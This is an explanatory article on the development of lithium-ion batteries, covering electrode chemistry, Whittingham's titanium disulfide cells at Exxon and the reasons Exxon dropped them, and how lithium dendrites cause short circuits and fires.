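# Lithium-ion batteries from Whittingham's 1970s cells to Sony's 1991 product, and whether AGI needs a similar chain of discoveries

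## What is a lithium-ion battery, and what parts does it need?

A lithium-ion battery is a rechargeable battery that stores and releases energy by moving lithium ions (lithium atoms that have each lost an electron) between two solid electrodes. Both electrodes are hosts, which are solids with gaps in their structure that the ions can slide into and out of. Neither electrode contains metallic lithium in normal use. Sony released the first commercial lithium-ion cells in 1991, and batteries of this type now power phones, laptops and electric cars. M. Stanley Whittingham, John B. Goodenough and Akira Yoshino shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on lithium-ion batteries.

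*The Origins of the Lithium Battery* (Whittingham, 2019) dates the idea of a rechargeable lithium battery to 1972, in the corporate laboratories of the oil company Exxon. Sony's product came nineteen years later. Only some of the necessary parts existed in 1972, and we need to know what each part does to see which were missing.

### One discharge and one charge

A cell is the smallest working unit of a battery. Its negative electrode, the anode, gives up lithium ions while the cell discharges, and its positive electrode, the cathode, takes them in. Battery engineers keep these names during charging, although the electrodes then swap chemical roles. *A retrospective on lithium-ion batteries* (Xie and Lu, 2020) describes a typical modern cell with a graphite anode and a lithium cobalt oxide (LiCoO2) cathode. A thin porous sheet called the separator lies between the electrodes and is soaked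 in electrolyte. The electrolyte is a lithium salt dissolved in organic solvents. Each electrode has a metal foil behind it, called the current collector, which is usually copper for the anode and aluminium for the cathode.

In a charged cell the lithium sits between the carbon layers of the graphite. When someone switches on a device, an electron leaves the graphite through the copper foil, passes through the device, and enters the cobalt oxide through the aluminium foil. The matching lithium ion cannot travel through a wire. It leaves the graphite for the electrolyte, picks up a shell of solvent molecules, drifts through the pores of the separator, sheds the shell at the surface of the cathode and slides between two layers of cobalt oxide. In simplified form, the two halves of the reaction are:

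Anode: LiC6 → 6C + Li⁺ + e⁻

Cathode: CoO2 + Li⁺ + e⁻ → LiCoO2

The reaction releases energy because lithium is more stable in the cobalt oxide than in the graphite. A device can use that energy only if the electrons travel through the external circuit. If they could cross inside the cell, the same reaction would produce only heat. The liquid electrolyte must therefore carry ions and block electrons, and the separator must keep the electrodes from touching while letting the electrolyte through.

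Charging reverses every step. The charger moves an electron from the cobalt oxide to the graphite, and an ion moves back through the electrolyte. Yoshino (2019), in *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery*, attributes the long service life of these cells to the absence of any chemical transformation in the process. The hosts stay nearly unchanged as ions enter and leave. In a lead–acid car battery, by contrast, discharging turns the lead of one electrode and the lead oxide of the other into lead sulfate, and charging has to rebuild the original solids. Chemists call the reversible insertion of ions into a host intercalation, a word that, as Whittingham notes, originally referred to the insertion of 29 February into the calendar.

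### Voltage, capacity and stored energy

Voltage is the energy that each unit of charge delivers. A cell's voltage is the difference between the potentials of its two electrodes, so a good cathode has a high potential and a good anode has a low one. Lithium researchers usually measure these potentials against lithium metal, which they set at zero. *Brief History of Early Lithium-Battery Development* (Reddy, Mauger and colleagues, 2020) puts lithium cobalt oxide at 3.9 V on this scale, and *Toward Practical High-Energy and High-Power Lithium Battery Anodes* gives carbon an average of 0.17 V. A cell that pairs them should deliver about 3.7 V.

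Capacity is the amount of charge that a cell can deliver, measured in ampere-hours (Ah). For a single electrode material the useful quantity is the specific capacity, the charge per gram, and its theoretical maximum follows from the chemical formula alone:

Q = nF / 3.6M

Here Q is the specific capacity in milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g), n is the number of electrons each formula unit exchanges, F is the Faraday constant (96,485 coulombs, the charge on one mole of electrons) and M is the molar mass in grams per mole. The factor 3.6 converts coulombs into milliampere-hours, since one milliampere-hour is 3.6 coulombs. When each formula unit exchanges one electron, Q equals 26,801 divided by M.

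| Material | n | M (g/mol) | Theoretical capacity (mAh/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium metal, Li | 1 | 6.94 | about 3,860 |
| Carbon, filled to LiC6 | 1 | 72.07 (six carbon atoms) | 372 |
| Titanium disulfide, TiS2 | 1 | 111.99 | 239 |
| Lithium cobalt oxide, LiCoO2 | 1 | 97.87 | 274 |

By convention, the figure for carbon excludes the weight of the lithium. *Feasibility of Lithium Storage on Graphene and Its Derivatives* (2013) includes it, which lowers the figure to 340 mAh/g. The convention for cobalt oxide is to include the lithium, because manufacturers put that compound into the cell with the lithium already in it.

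Cobalt oxide also stores less charge in practice than in theory. It withstands repeated cycling only while at least half of its lithium stays in place, which limits its usable capacity to about 137 mAh/g, according to *First-principles analysis of the interplay between electronic structure and volume change* (2023). Whittingham explains that the stacking of atoms in layered oxides can change as lithium leaves, which harms long-term reversibility.

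The hosts weigh much more than the lithium they hold. To deliver one ampere-hour (Ah), a cell must move about a quarter of a gram of lithium. Holding that lithium takes 2.7 g of graphite at one end and 7.3 g of cobalt oxide at the other, where only half the lithium is usable. These 10 g of active material deliver 1 Ah at 3.7 V, or 3.7 watt-hours (Wh).

That is 370 Wh per kilogram, but only for the active materials. Specific energy, the stored energy per kilogram (Wh/kg), and energy density, the stored energy per litre (Wh/L), normally describe the whole cell, including foils, separator, electrolyte and casing. The result depends heavily on what is counted. *BatteryMat* (2026) multiplies voltage by theoretical capacity to get 1,220 Wh per kilogram of cobalt oxide, assuming all the lithium comes out. The first commercial lithium-ion cell stored about 80 Wh/kg and 200 Wh/L, according to *Lithium-Ion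 Batteries* (2019), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the Nobel Prize. That cell's weight included the inactive parts, and it used a form of carbon that held only about half as much lithium as graphite.

Cycle life is the number of times a cell can be charged and discharged before its capacity drops below a set share of the original, commonly 80%. Commercial lithium-ion cells typically manage between 400 and 1,200 cycles. To keep 80% of its capacity after 500 cycles, a cell can lose no more than about 0.045% per cycle, so a side reaction too slight to notice in a single discharge can ruin a rechargeable battery.

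### Why lithium, and why not in water

The common rechargeable batteries before lithium-ion, such as lead–acid and nickel–cadmium, use water-based electrolytes. This limits their voltage, because a high enough voltage splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Yoshino puts the practical limit at around 1.5 V per cell. The thermodynamic threshold for splitting water is only 1.23 V, but the gases form slowly on some electrodes, and *Family Tree for Aqueous Organic Redox Couples for Redox Flow Battery Electrolytes* reports that this can extend the usable range to 2.0 V. Lead–acid cells reach about 2 V for the same reason, so a 12 V car battery needs six of them in series.

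*Advances in Aqueous Electrolyte Engineering* recounts how researchers in 2015 raised the voltage ceiling to about 3 V by dissolving so much lithium salt that almost no free water remained. Battery designers in the 1970s had no such electrolyte. Since stored energy is charge multiplied by voltage, they could expect at least twice the energy from the same charge if they replaced water with a liquid that tolerated 3 V or more.

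Lithium was the obvious metal for such a cell. It is the lightest metal, at 0.53 g/cm³, and its standard potential is 3.05 V below that of the hydrogen electrode, which gives a high cell voltage. *Recent Advances and Perspectives of Carbon-Based Nanostructures as Anode Materials* lists lithium's capacity as 3,860 mAh/g, compared with 820 for zinc and 260 for lead. But lithium is so light that a cubic centimetre of zinc yields nearly three times as much charge, and lithium's higher voltage has to make up the difference.

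The same low potential rules out water. Lithium metal reacts with water to form lithium hydroxide and hydrogen gas. A charger also couldn't restore a lithium-metal anode in a water-based electrolyte, because the current would turn water into hydrogen long before it deposited any lithium. The solvent that replaced water had to dissolve lithium salts, let ions move quickly, stay liquid at working temperatures and resist breakdown at both electrodes. No known organic solvent fully meets the last condition. Xie and Lu point out that lithium metal breaks down practically all known non-aqueous electrolytes, and that the reaction stops only if its products form a protective film on the anode. This film, called the solid electrolyte interphase, has to let lithium ions through while keeping electrons away from the liquid.

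### The groundwork before 1972

Harris (1958) identified a family of suitable solvents in his doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, *Electrochemical Studies in Cyclic Esters*. He measured how well inorganic salts dissolve and conduct in four organic liquids, including propylene carbonate and ethylene carbonate, and then tried to deposit metals from the solutions. He obtained metallic lithium from lithium bromide in propylene carbonate, with only slight evolution of gas. Harris ran his deposition tests mainly in propylene carbonate and expected the closely related ethylene carbonate to behave similarly. That was a reasonable guess for plating metals, but the difference between the two solvents later proved decisive for graphite anodes.

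Organic electrolytes were soon used in disposable batteries. Reddy and colleagues record that 3 V lithium cells were on the market from the late 1960s and that prototypes from around 1970 already had polypropylene separators. A disposable cell never has to return lithium to its anode. Recharging remained unsolved because lithium returning to a metal anode tends to form dendrites, which are needles or moss-like tufts that can short-circuit the cell.

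Meanwhile, work on a ceramic called beta-alumina changed chemists' view of how freely ions could move through a solid. Beta-alumina is a sodium aluminium oxide that manufacturers used to line glass-melting tanks. In 1967 Y. Yao and J. T. Kummer reported that sodium ions move through it very easily. *Ionic Motion in Solid Electrolytes* likens its conductivity at room temperature to that of salt water. The Ford Motor Company proposed using the ceramic as the electrolyte in a battery with electrodes of molten sodium and molten sulfur. The battery had to run at 300–350 °C.

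A by-product of this work was more useful for lithium batteries. Ordinary metal electrodes could not be used to measure such a high ionic conductivity, because they conduct electrons but not ions. Whittingham and his colleagues therefore used tungsten bronzes, oxides that conduct both and whose sodium content can vary widely. An electrode for an intercalation battery needs the same combination of properties, and Whittingham says the search for such solids played a key role in the lithium battery's origin.

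Chemists already knew of materials that could host lithium. In 1965 the German chemist Walter Rüdorff treated titanium disulfide, a layered solid, with lithium dissolved in liquid ammonia and obtained Li0.6TiS2, in which the lithium sits between the layers. Chemists made LiC6, graphite filled with lithium, in the same year. Both were made by ordinary chemical reactions rather than in a battery, and Xie and Lu note that titanium disulfide did not become a battery cathode until 1973. Rüdorff and Ulrich Hofmann had also built a cell with two host electrodes in 1938, moving hydrogen sulfate ions back and forth between two pieces of graphite.

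Battery scientists were slow to connect these findings with their own work. As late as 1972, according to Whittingham, they described the reaction of lithium with vanadium oxide (V2O5) as producing two new solids, V2O4 and Li2O. The reaction is in fact intercalation, in which the lithium enters the oxide's lattice.

Researchers from the two fields met at Belgirate, on Lake Maggiore in Italy, from 5 to 15 September 1972, at a NATO-sponsored institute. Van Gool edited the proceedings, *Fast ion transport in solids* (1973). Brian Steele, who organised the meeting, suggested transition-metal disulfides as intercalation electrodes. Michel Armand, a French electrochemist, proposed several oxides and reported on an electrode of chromium oxide held between graphite layers. Reddy and colleagues trace the concept of the solid-solution electrode, whose lithium content varies continuously within a single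 structure, to these discussions.

### What a host electrode must do

Most researchers at that time took it for granted that the anode would be lithium metal, so they looked for hosts to serve as cathodes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, citing a review that Whittingham published in 1978, lists seven requirements for such a material:

1. Taking in lithium releases a large amount of free energy, and the amount stays nearly constant as the host fills. This gives a high and steady voltage.
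2. The host accommodates a wide range of lithium contents with very little change in its structure.
3. Lithium ions diffuse through it quickly, so that the cell can deliver a useful current.
4. The insertion is reversible.
5. The host conducts electrons well.
6. It does not dissolve in the electrolyte, and solvent molecules do not enter it along with the ions, a fault known as co-intercalation.
7. It works at close to ordinary temperature and pressure.

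Beta-alumina conducts ions quickly but fails the fifth requirement, so it can serve as an electrolyte but not as an electrode. Titanium disulfide comes close to meeting all seven requirements. It conducts like a metal and expands by less than 10% as it fills with lithium. An anode host must meet the same requirements, except that it should hold lithium weakly rather than strongly, because a higher anode potential lowers the cell voltage. Graphite holds lithium weakly, but it failed the sixth requirement in the electrolytes of the 1970s.

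By the end of 1972, battery designers had lithium metal, organic electrolytes and porous separators to work with. The following parts came later. Their dates are from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and from Reddy and colleagues.

| Date | Part | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 (proposal), 1976 (working cell) | Intercalation cathode of titanium disulfide in a rechargeable lithium cell | Whittingham, Exxon |
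| 1979–1980 | Lithium cobalt oxide cathode | Goodenough and co-workers, Oxford |
| 1980 | Laboratory cell with two lithium hosts, an idea of Armand's | Lazzari and Scrosati |
| 1985 | Carbon anode that survives repeated cycling | Yoshino's group, Asahi Kasei |
| 1990 | Ethylene carbonate electrolyte that protects graphite | Fong, von Sacken and Dahn |
| 1991 | Complete lithium-ion cell on sale | Sony |

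## What did Exxon's titanium disulfide battery achieve, and why did Exxon stop?

Whittingham joined Exxon in September 1972, in a group that studied superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. By December he had a working rechargeable lithium battery. Exxon's managers expected oil to run out and wanted other businesses to fall back on. Whittingham recalled in InsideClimate News' *Nobel Prize in Chemistry Honors 3 Who Enabled a ‘Fossil Fuel-Free World’* (2019) that he could work on anything related to energy except petroleum and chemicals. He said in Batteries International's *Stanley Whittingham* (2016) that any equipment he asked for arrived within a week.

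### From superconductors to a battery

Fred Gamble, a physical chemist, led the group, which inserted atoms and molecules between the layers of tantalum disulfide (TaS2) to see how this changed the temperature at which the solid becomes superconducting. The compound with potassium had the highest temperature. Whittingham found that he could make this compound simply by putting tantalum disulfide crystals into a solution of potassium hydroxide in water.

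Potassium metal reacts violently with water and releases hydrogen. The potassium between the sulfide layers released none, so its energy there had to be much lower than in the metal. A battery that moved potassium from the metal into the sulfide could deliver the difference as electricity.

Whittingham then turned to lithium and sodium because potassium metal was too dangerous. He also replaced tantalum with titanium, whose atoms weigh about a quarter as much. Tantalum disulfide can store at most 109 mAh/g, less than half the capacity of titanium disulfide (TiS2).

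Titanium disulfide also conducts electrons so well that the cathode needs no added carbon, and lithium diffuses through it fast enough for even a single crystal to work as an electrode. It keeps the same structure from TiS2 to LiTiS2, whereas many other solids change structure partway through, which takes energy and strains the material. It expands slightly as lithium enters and shrinks back when the lithium leaves. One drawback is that the voltage slopes downward during discharge. Whittingham explains that the electrons arriving with the lithium gradually fill the sulfide's conduction band, the range of energies open to mobile electrons, so each further ion releases a little less energy.

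In January 1973, according to Battery Technology's *Fifty Years Later*, Whittingham spent five or ten minutes explaining the battery to a subcommittee of Exxon's board. Within a week the company decided to invest. It filed a US patent application that September. Bell Labs had assembled a similar group of scientists, and Whittingham told Batteries International that Exxon's papers from this period contained a lot of basic science and no mention of batteries. His paper describing the battery appeared in *Science* in 1976.

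### What the 1976 results showed

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives three main figures from that paper: a voltage of 2.5 V, a current of 10 milliamperes per square centimetre of electrode (mA/cm²) and 1,100 cycles. These figures do not all describe the same cell. Whittingham's patent *Chalcogenide battery* (1977) describes what appear to be the same experiments in more detail.

The 10 mA/cm² figure came from a single 10 mg crystal of titanium disulfide. Whittingham soldered it to a copper wire and placed it opposite a strip of lithium in a solution of lithium hexafluorophosphate in propylene carbonate. The new cell gave about 3.0 V with no current flowing. The voltage was 2.30 V when the cell was a quarter discharged and 2.04 V when it was three-quarters discharged. When he short-circuited the cell, the current peaked briefly at around 10 mA/cm² and then fell, but this showed that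 lithium could enter the crystal quickly. By 1978 Exxon had a cell that charged and discharged steadily at the same current density.

For the cycling test Whittingham built a different cell. Its cathode was about 0.1 g of titanium disulfide powder, bound with Teflon and pressed into a steel screen, with lithium sheets on both sides. The electrolyte was lithium perchlorate in a mixture of two ethers, tetrahydrofuran and dimethoxyethane. He discharged the cell to 20% of its capacity and then cycled it at 1 mA/cm² for 14 minutes at a time, using only 4% of the theoretical capacity in each cycle. After more than 1,100 cycles he discharged the cell completely. It then accepted over 80% of its theoretical capacity when recharged and delivered over 70% on the next discharge.

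Over the whole run, 1,100 cycles at 4% moved as much charge as 44 full discharges. The test was also easy on the anode, because the cell contained a huge surplus of lithium. Makrides, Abraham and colleagues (1990), in *Rechargeable Li/TiS2 AA Cells*, give a formula that shows how much a surplus matters. Their company, EIC Laboratories, developed lithium–titanium disulfide cells for years after Exxon's early work. When every cycle uses the cell's full capacity, the formula reduces to:

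N = (R₀ − Rₑ) / (1 − E)

N is the number of cycles. R₀ is the amount of lithium in the new cell, as a multiple of what one full discharge uses, and Rₑ is the multiple left when the cell fails, typically 0.7. E is the plating efficiency, the fraction of the lithium returned to the anode on each charge that can be used again. EIC's cell started with 3.2 times the necessary lithium and lasted 250 full cycles, which implies an efficiency of 99%, since (3.2 − 0.7) / 0.01 = 250.

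Whittingham's test cell held half a gram of lithium, enough for about 1,930 mAh, while its cathode could store only about 24 mAh, so R₀, the ratio of the two, was about 80. Each cycle used only 4% of the cathode's capacity, so the cell had enough lithium for about 2,000 cycles even if none of the lithium returned to the anode could be used again. The 1,100 cycles are good evidence that titanium disulfide takes in and gives up lithium reversibly, but almost no evidence about whether a lithium anode can be recharged.

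Whittingham tested other cells more severely. One with a different electrolyte delivered 94% of its theoretical capacity on its first discharge, at a high current. It averaged a little over 58% over 16 cycles at that current or twice it.

The patent also covers a cell that contains no lithium metal when new. Whittingham made the cathode, LiTiS2, by soaking titanium disulfide in a solution of butyllithium. The cell's voltage was 1.87 V, but it could deliver almost no energy until he charged it, because it was assembled in the discharged state, with all the lithium in the cathode. LiTiS2 is fairly stable in air, so a manufacturer could avoid handling lithium metal under argon. Whittingham credits Exxon's patent attorney with prompting the idea by asking what else the inventors could do. Nearly all lithium-ion cells are now assembled discharged. In Exxon's version, however, the first charge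 deposited lithium metal on a bare metal anode, so the cell still had to plate and strip lithium on every cycle.

### The cells that Exxon built and sold

Exxon Enterprises, the company's new-venture arm, made lithium batteries in a range of sizes. The Academy reports cells of up to 45 Wh. Batteries International gives 45 Ah, which at this cell's voltage would be about twice as much energy, so one source probably has the wrong unit. At an electric vehicle show in Chicago in 1977, Exxon exhibited 6 by 4 by 1 inch cells and ran a demonstration with them throughout the show.

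The products that reached customers were much smaller. Exxon made small batches of button cells for a Swiss company, Ebauches SA, which used them in solar-powered timepieces. P. Malachesky of Exxon described two models at a NASA battery workshop in 1979, a watch cell of about 25 mAh and a larger cell of about 90 mAh suited to clocks. A solar watch needed little from its cell. Malachesky (1980), in *The Exxon Rechargeable Cells*, put the average current at 2 to 3 microamperes, or about 20 mAh per year, and sunlight kept recharging the cell.

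Both models had an anode of lithium–aluminium alloy instead of pure lithium. Workers put a sheet of each metal into the cell, and the metals combined after the electrolyte was added. Whittingham says the alloy was used for safety, because pure lithium tended to form dendrites. Inside Science's *How Some Nobel Prize-Winning Battery Research Weathered the Test of Time* (2019) reports that Exxon added aluminium after cells with pure lithium anodes caused a series of laboratory fires. Malachesky cited lithium's reaction with the electrolyte and watchmakers' demand for a battery close to 1.5 V. The alloy lowered the working voltage to between 2.0 and 1.4 V.

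The alloy did not withstand deep discharge because it swells as it takes up lithium, shrinks as it releases it, and eventually crumbles. In Exxon's tests, the watch cell lost about half its capacity in seven deep cycles. The cell did much better when each cycle used only 5% of its capacity. After 211 such cycles, its internal resistance had risen from about 24 to 60 ohms, still below the 100 ohms at which a quartz watch might stop, and it could still deliver 15 to 19 mAh in a deep discharge. Malachesky calculated that the cells could deliver enough total charge to run a watch for more than ten years.

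Exxon also tried a version of the larger cell with a pure lithium anode and an electrolyte from EIC. It stored 40 to 50 mAh more than the alloy version, but its capacity began to drop after 20 to 25 deep cycles.

Histories of the battery often state that Exxon's practical cell lasted no more than about 50 cycles. That figure is for the cell with the alloy anode. It does not contradict the laboratory cell's 1,100 cycles, which were measured with a different anode and at a different depth of discharge. For the button cells, 50 deep cycles would be an overestimate. Converting each test into full discharges makes the results easier to compare.

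| Cell | Anode | Capacity used per cycle | Cycles | Equivalent full discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon laboratory cell | Lithium, about 80 times the amount needed | 4% | Over 1,100 | About 44 |
| Exxon laboratory cell at high current | Lithium | 58% on average | 16 | About 9 |
| Exxon watch cell | Lithium–aluminium | Nearly all | 7, by which time capacity had halved | About 5 |
| Exxon watch cell | Lithium–aluminium | 5% | 211, still working | About 11 |
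| Exxon larger button cell, experimental | Lithium | Nearly all | 20–25 before fading | 20–25 |
| EIC AA cell, 1990 | Lithium, 3.2 times the amount needed | All | 250 | Up to 250 |

None of Exxon's cells in the table came close to the several hundred deep cycles that an electric car or a portable computer would need.

Pereira, Amatucci and colleagues (2015), in *Lithium–titanium disulfide rechargeable cell performance after 35 years of storage*, tested four unused button cells that Whittingham and a former Exxon colleague had kept. The cells retained more than half their capacity after 35 years, whereas Inside Science gives the typical shelf life of an alkaline battery as about ten years. Whittingham attributed the result to expensive construction and very good seals, which kept out air. Because the cells were unused, the test measured storage life rather than cycle life. Whittingham also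 had a solar clock from 1977 that was still running in his office in 2019, but a clock discharges its battery only slightly between charges.

### Why Exxon stopped

Exxon was already trying to leave the battery business in 1979, when Malachesky ended his talk by offering the technology for licence. Some production continued into the early 1980s, and the company eventually licensed the battery to three firms, one each in Asia, Europe and the United States. Whittingham recalled little discussion of the decision. He had probably left battery research by then, since he ran Exxon's chemical engineering division for about four years before leaving the company in 1984. The usual histories don't include any internal Exxon document that gives the reasons, and the explanations come from participants' memories and later writers.

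The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences blames dendrites. In its account, these growths caused short circuits that could start fires, and commercial development essentially halted because the problem was so hard to solve. The laboratory fires and the switch to an alloy support this explanation. But the cells Exxon sold already used the alloy, so the fire risk of pure lithium cannot by itself explain why the company gave them up. Exxon had no large battery to sell because pure lithium was dangerous and the safer alloy failed after a few deep discharges.

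The electrolyte was another hazard. Exxon's early cells used lithium perchlorate dissolved in dioxolane, an ether. Perchlorates are strong oxidisers and the solvent is a fuel, so the mixture can explode. Rao, Francis and colleagues studied the danger in *Hazard Investigations of LiClO4 / Dioxolane Electrolyte* (1980). Francis had also been in charge of titanium disulfide for Exxon's button cells. The Academy notes that Exxon changed to a borate salt, although lithium plated less well from it. The change made the cells safer but reduced their performance. The hazard is weak evidence for why Exxon abandoned the programme, because by 1979 Exxon had already tested an alternative from EIC based on lithium hexafluoroarsenate. Makrides and colleagues were still using that salt in 1990.

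Many later accounts point to the price of titanium disulfide, which they put at about $1,000 per kilogram in the 1970s, and to its reaction with moisture, which gives off hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. To make the crystals in the patent, Whittingham heated titanium wire and sulfur in a sealed quartz tube for 25 days, then spent another 20 days turning the powder into crystals. A factory would have used a different method. Exxon arranged for two large European companies to make battery-grade material from titanium tetrachloride and hydrogen sulfide. Pigment makers already produced titanium tetrachloride in bulk and only had to react it with hydrogen sulfide instead of air. Whittingham (2021), in *Lithium titanium disulfide cathodes*, lists a 1977 patent for a production process. Makrides and colleagues wrote that the material could be made cheaply, and that the hard part was forming the powder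 into long, even and flexible cathodes.

Moisture caused problems in manufacturing. EIC found that cells it assembled in a dry room lost charge in storage during their early cycles, while cells from a sealed dry-box were expected to lose almost none. It traced the loss to elemental sulfur, which had probably formed while workers processed the titanium disulfide into electrodes. The sulfur dissolved during discharge and carried charge back and forth between the electrodes. Adding small amounts of metals such as aluminium or copper removed the sulfur and solved the problem. High cost and sensitivity to moisture may have discouraged Exxon, but engineers had ways to address both.

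Whittingham said that the market was not going to be big enough and that "our invention was just too early", according to *Long Hard Road*, a history of the battery quoted in Battery Technology. Battery Technology adds that Exxon considered the watch business insignificant. Malachesky's talk supports this by showing how few watches the cells suited. They worked in quartz watches with hands, but not in those with liquid crystal displays, whose backlights needed pulses of 7.5 to 15 milliamperes. Selling a 25 mAh cell that might last a watch ten years was a very small business for a company of Exxon's size.

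The last explanation, that Exxon lost interest in alternatives to oil, fits the dates poorly. Battery Technology links the decision to the end of the oil crisis that began in 1973, and Batteries International says enthusiasm for electric cars collapsed at the end of the 1970s. But Exxon was offering licences in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution, and oil prices more than doubled over 1979 and 1980. Exxon had not abandoned electric transport either. It delivered a prototype petrol–electric hybrid car to Toyota in 1981, according to InsideClimate News. Its interest in alternative energy may have declined later, but that does not explain why it was already trying to license the battery in 1979.

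The safety problem and the small market are the best supported of these causes, and they reinforced each other. The large market Exxon had in mind was electric vehicles, which need big cells that survive hundreds of deep cycles. Exxon could not build such a cell safely with pure lithium, and the alloy did not last. That left products that barely discharge their batteries, mainly the solar watch. A better anode would have opened more of the market, and a larger market for small batteries might have persuaded Exxon to keep working on the anode.

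Titanium disulfide continued to do well in other laboratories. *Advances in Li-TiS2 cell technology* records that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory compared several cathode materials for future space missions and chose titanium disulfide for its reversibility. EIC's AA cell of 1990 stored 130 Wh/kg, compared with roughly 80 Wh/kg for Sony's first lithium-ion cell a year later, but it had to be charged slowly overnight. Developers then made the cathodes thinner, so that each charge deposited less lithium on a given area of anode. *Long cycle life rechargeable lithium/titanium disulfide cells* reports more than 600 full discharges from AA cells of this kind. Fresh cells did not vent when crushed or externally short-circuited, but repeatedly cycled cells sometimes did.

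## Why did rechargeable lithium-metal batteries catch fire?

Rechargeable lithium-metal batteries caught fire because lithium built up unevenly on the anode during charging, forming whiskers and branches. Some of these crossed the separator, touched the cathode and short-circuited the cell. Exxon's engineers encountered the problem in their laboratory in the 1970s. It reached the public in 1989, when a portable phone with a battery from the Canadian company Moli Energy caught fire in Japan.

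### How lithium grows through a cell

Lithium ions that reach a metal anode pick up electrons and deposit wherever they land, because the metal has no fixed sites for them as a host electrode does. The protective film on the anode, the solid electrolyte interphase, is uneven, so lithium deposits faster where ions pass through it more easily.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Transition of lithium growth mechanisms in liquid electrolytes*, filmed what happens next. They filled a thin glass tube with a common lithium-ion electrolyte, pushed a piece of lithium into each end, about 5 mm apart, and passed a constant current of 2.61 mA/cm². The lithium first grew as moss, a tangle of whiskers. New metal formed at the roots and pushed the tips outward, but the tips barely changed shape. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier explanation that stress builds up in the metal beneath the film and squeezes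 the whiskers out. Each whisker then grows its own insulating film, so the moss cannot merge into solid metal, even under pressure.

After about 40 minutes the voltage rose steeply and a thin, branched growth shot out of the moss. This one grew at its tips, because the current had used up the salt near the anode and the few ions still arriving from the liquid reached the parts that stuck out furthest. Simulations in *Dendrite formation in rechargeable lithium-metal batteries* (2022) reproduce the feedback in which the electric field pulls ions away from the valleys and towards the tips, making the tips longer and strengthening the field around them.

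Battery engineers usually call all these growths dendrites. Bai and colleagues would use the word only for the branched kind, because the two kinds have different causes. *Interactions between Lithium Growths and Nanoporous Ceramic Separators*, a later paper by Bai, Guo and colleagues, added a third, intermediate mode of growth. In New Electronics' *Whiskers, surface growth and dendrites in lithium batteries*, Peng Bai blames the long failure to find a remedy on the single name, which led researchers to look for one solution to three problems.

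Mossy lithium harms a cell even if it never reaches the cathode. During discharge its whiskers dissolve, and some break off or lose contact with the anode. This stranded metal, known as dead lithium, can no longer deliver charge. Each new whisker exposes fresh metal, which reacts with the solvent to form more film, so every cycle uses up lithium and electrolyte.

Researchers at Bar-Ilan University and the Israeli company Tadiran took apart dead AA cells to find out why they had failed. These cells hold only a thin layer of electrolyte between long electrodes wound into a spiral. According to *Factors which limit the cycle life of rechargeable lithium (metal) batteries* (2000), reactions in the cell eventually used up so much electrolyte that only part of the electrode still worked. That part had to carry all the current, and the higher current density produced dendrites that shorted the cell.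 Many cells failed without shorting, because their internal resistance had become too high.

### From short circuit to fire

Once a dendrite connects the electrodes, electrons can cross inside the cell, and the energy meant for the device becomes heat. *How do lithium batteries work* (2023), a guide from the electronics distributor Elfa, describes the temperature rising quickly towards lithium's melting point of 180 °C.

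The stored electricity is enough to do this, by a rough calculation. Reddy and colleagues put Moli's cells at 60–65 Wh/kg, and 60 Wh is 216 kilojoules. Warming a kilogram of battery by one degree takes roughly one kilojoule, so a fully charged cell could heat itself by about 200 °C if no heat escaped.

Chemical reactions add to this, because lithium reacts faster with the solvent as the cell warms, and each reaction releases more heat. A polypropylene separator melts at around 165 °C, which lets the electrodes touch over a much larger area. When the lithium melts, it loses the solid surface that supported its protective film. Thermal runaway begins when the reactions produce heat faster than the cell can lose it, and after that the temperature climbs without any further current. Vapour from the organic solvent burns if it escapes and meets a flame or a spark.

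### When branched dendrites start

The physicist Henry Sand worked out in 1901 how long a constant current takes to use up the salt next to an electrode. During charging, lithium ions leave the solution at the anode while the electric field drives the negative ions away from it, so the salt concentration at the surface falls. In a liquid that nothing stirs, it falls with the square root of time:

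c = c₀ − (2Jtₐ / zF) √(t / πD)

Setting c to zero gives Sand's time, after which branched dendrites can grow:

t = πD (zc₀F)² / 4(Jtₐ)²

Here c₀ is the original salt concentration, J is the current density, D is the rate at which the salt diffuses, z is the charge of the ion (1 for lithium), F is the Faraday constant and tₐ is the share of the current that the negative ions carry. Either doubling the current or halving the salt concentration cuts Sand's time to a quarter.

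For the experiment in the glass tube, c₀ was 1 mole per litre, tₐ was 0.62 and D was 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ cm²/s. At 2.61 mA/cm² the formula gives about 2,790 seconds, and the dendrite appeared at 2,678 seconds. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because Bai and colleagues calculated D from the same series of experiments. Other researchers had measured D at 3.0 to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ cm²/s, and with those values the formula would have given more than two hours.

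The formula also overstates the effect of current. In the experiments, the time was inversely proportional to the current to the power of 1.4 instead of 2, so doubling the current shortened it by a factor of about 2.6. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to liquid flow caused by the electric field in the depleted region.

A more important limitation is that Sand's time exists only above a certain current. Below this limiting current, diffusion replaces the salt as fast as the anode uses it, so the concentration never reaches zero. The limiting current rises as the electrodes move closer together: it was about 1 mA/cm² in the 5 mm tube and about 20 mA/cm² in a flat cell with a 0.3 mm gap. Most laboratory lithium anodes run well below it, but moss still grows on them. The formula therefore gives no safe current for lithium in general.

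The limiting current helps to explain why old cells are more dangerous than new ones. If film formation has removed half the dissolved salt and disabled half the electrode, the limiting current is halved and the current density on the remaining area is doubled. A cell that started well below the limit can then cross it, even if its owner charges it the same way as before.

### Why slow charging helps

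Charging slowly prevents branched dendrites by keeping the current below the limit. The Tadiran researchers found that fast charging also deposited lithium in small grains, which have a large surface area for their weight and so react more with the electrolyte. Slower charging made the electrolyte last longer, which delayed the crowding of current into the areas that still worked.

Slow charging does not prevent moss, however. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Moss-like growth of metal electrodes*, argue that moss appears when film formation competes with plating. They held electrodes at a voltage slightly too high for lithium to plate and still measured currents above 5 mA/cm² in three common electrolytes, all from side reactions. Typical plating experiments use less than 2 mA/cm², so film can form about as fast as metal at those currents.

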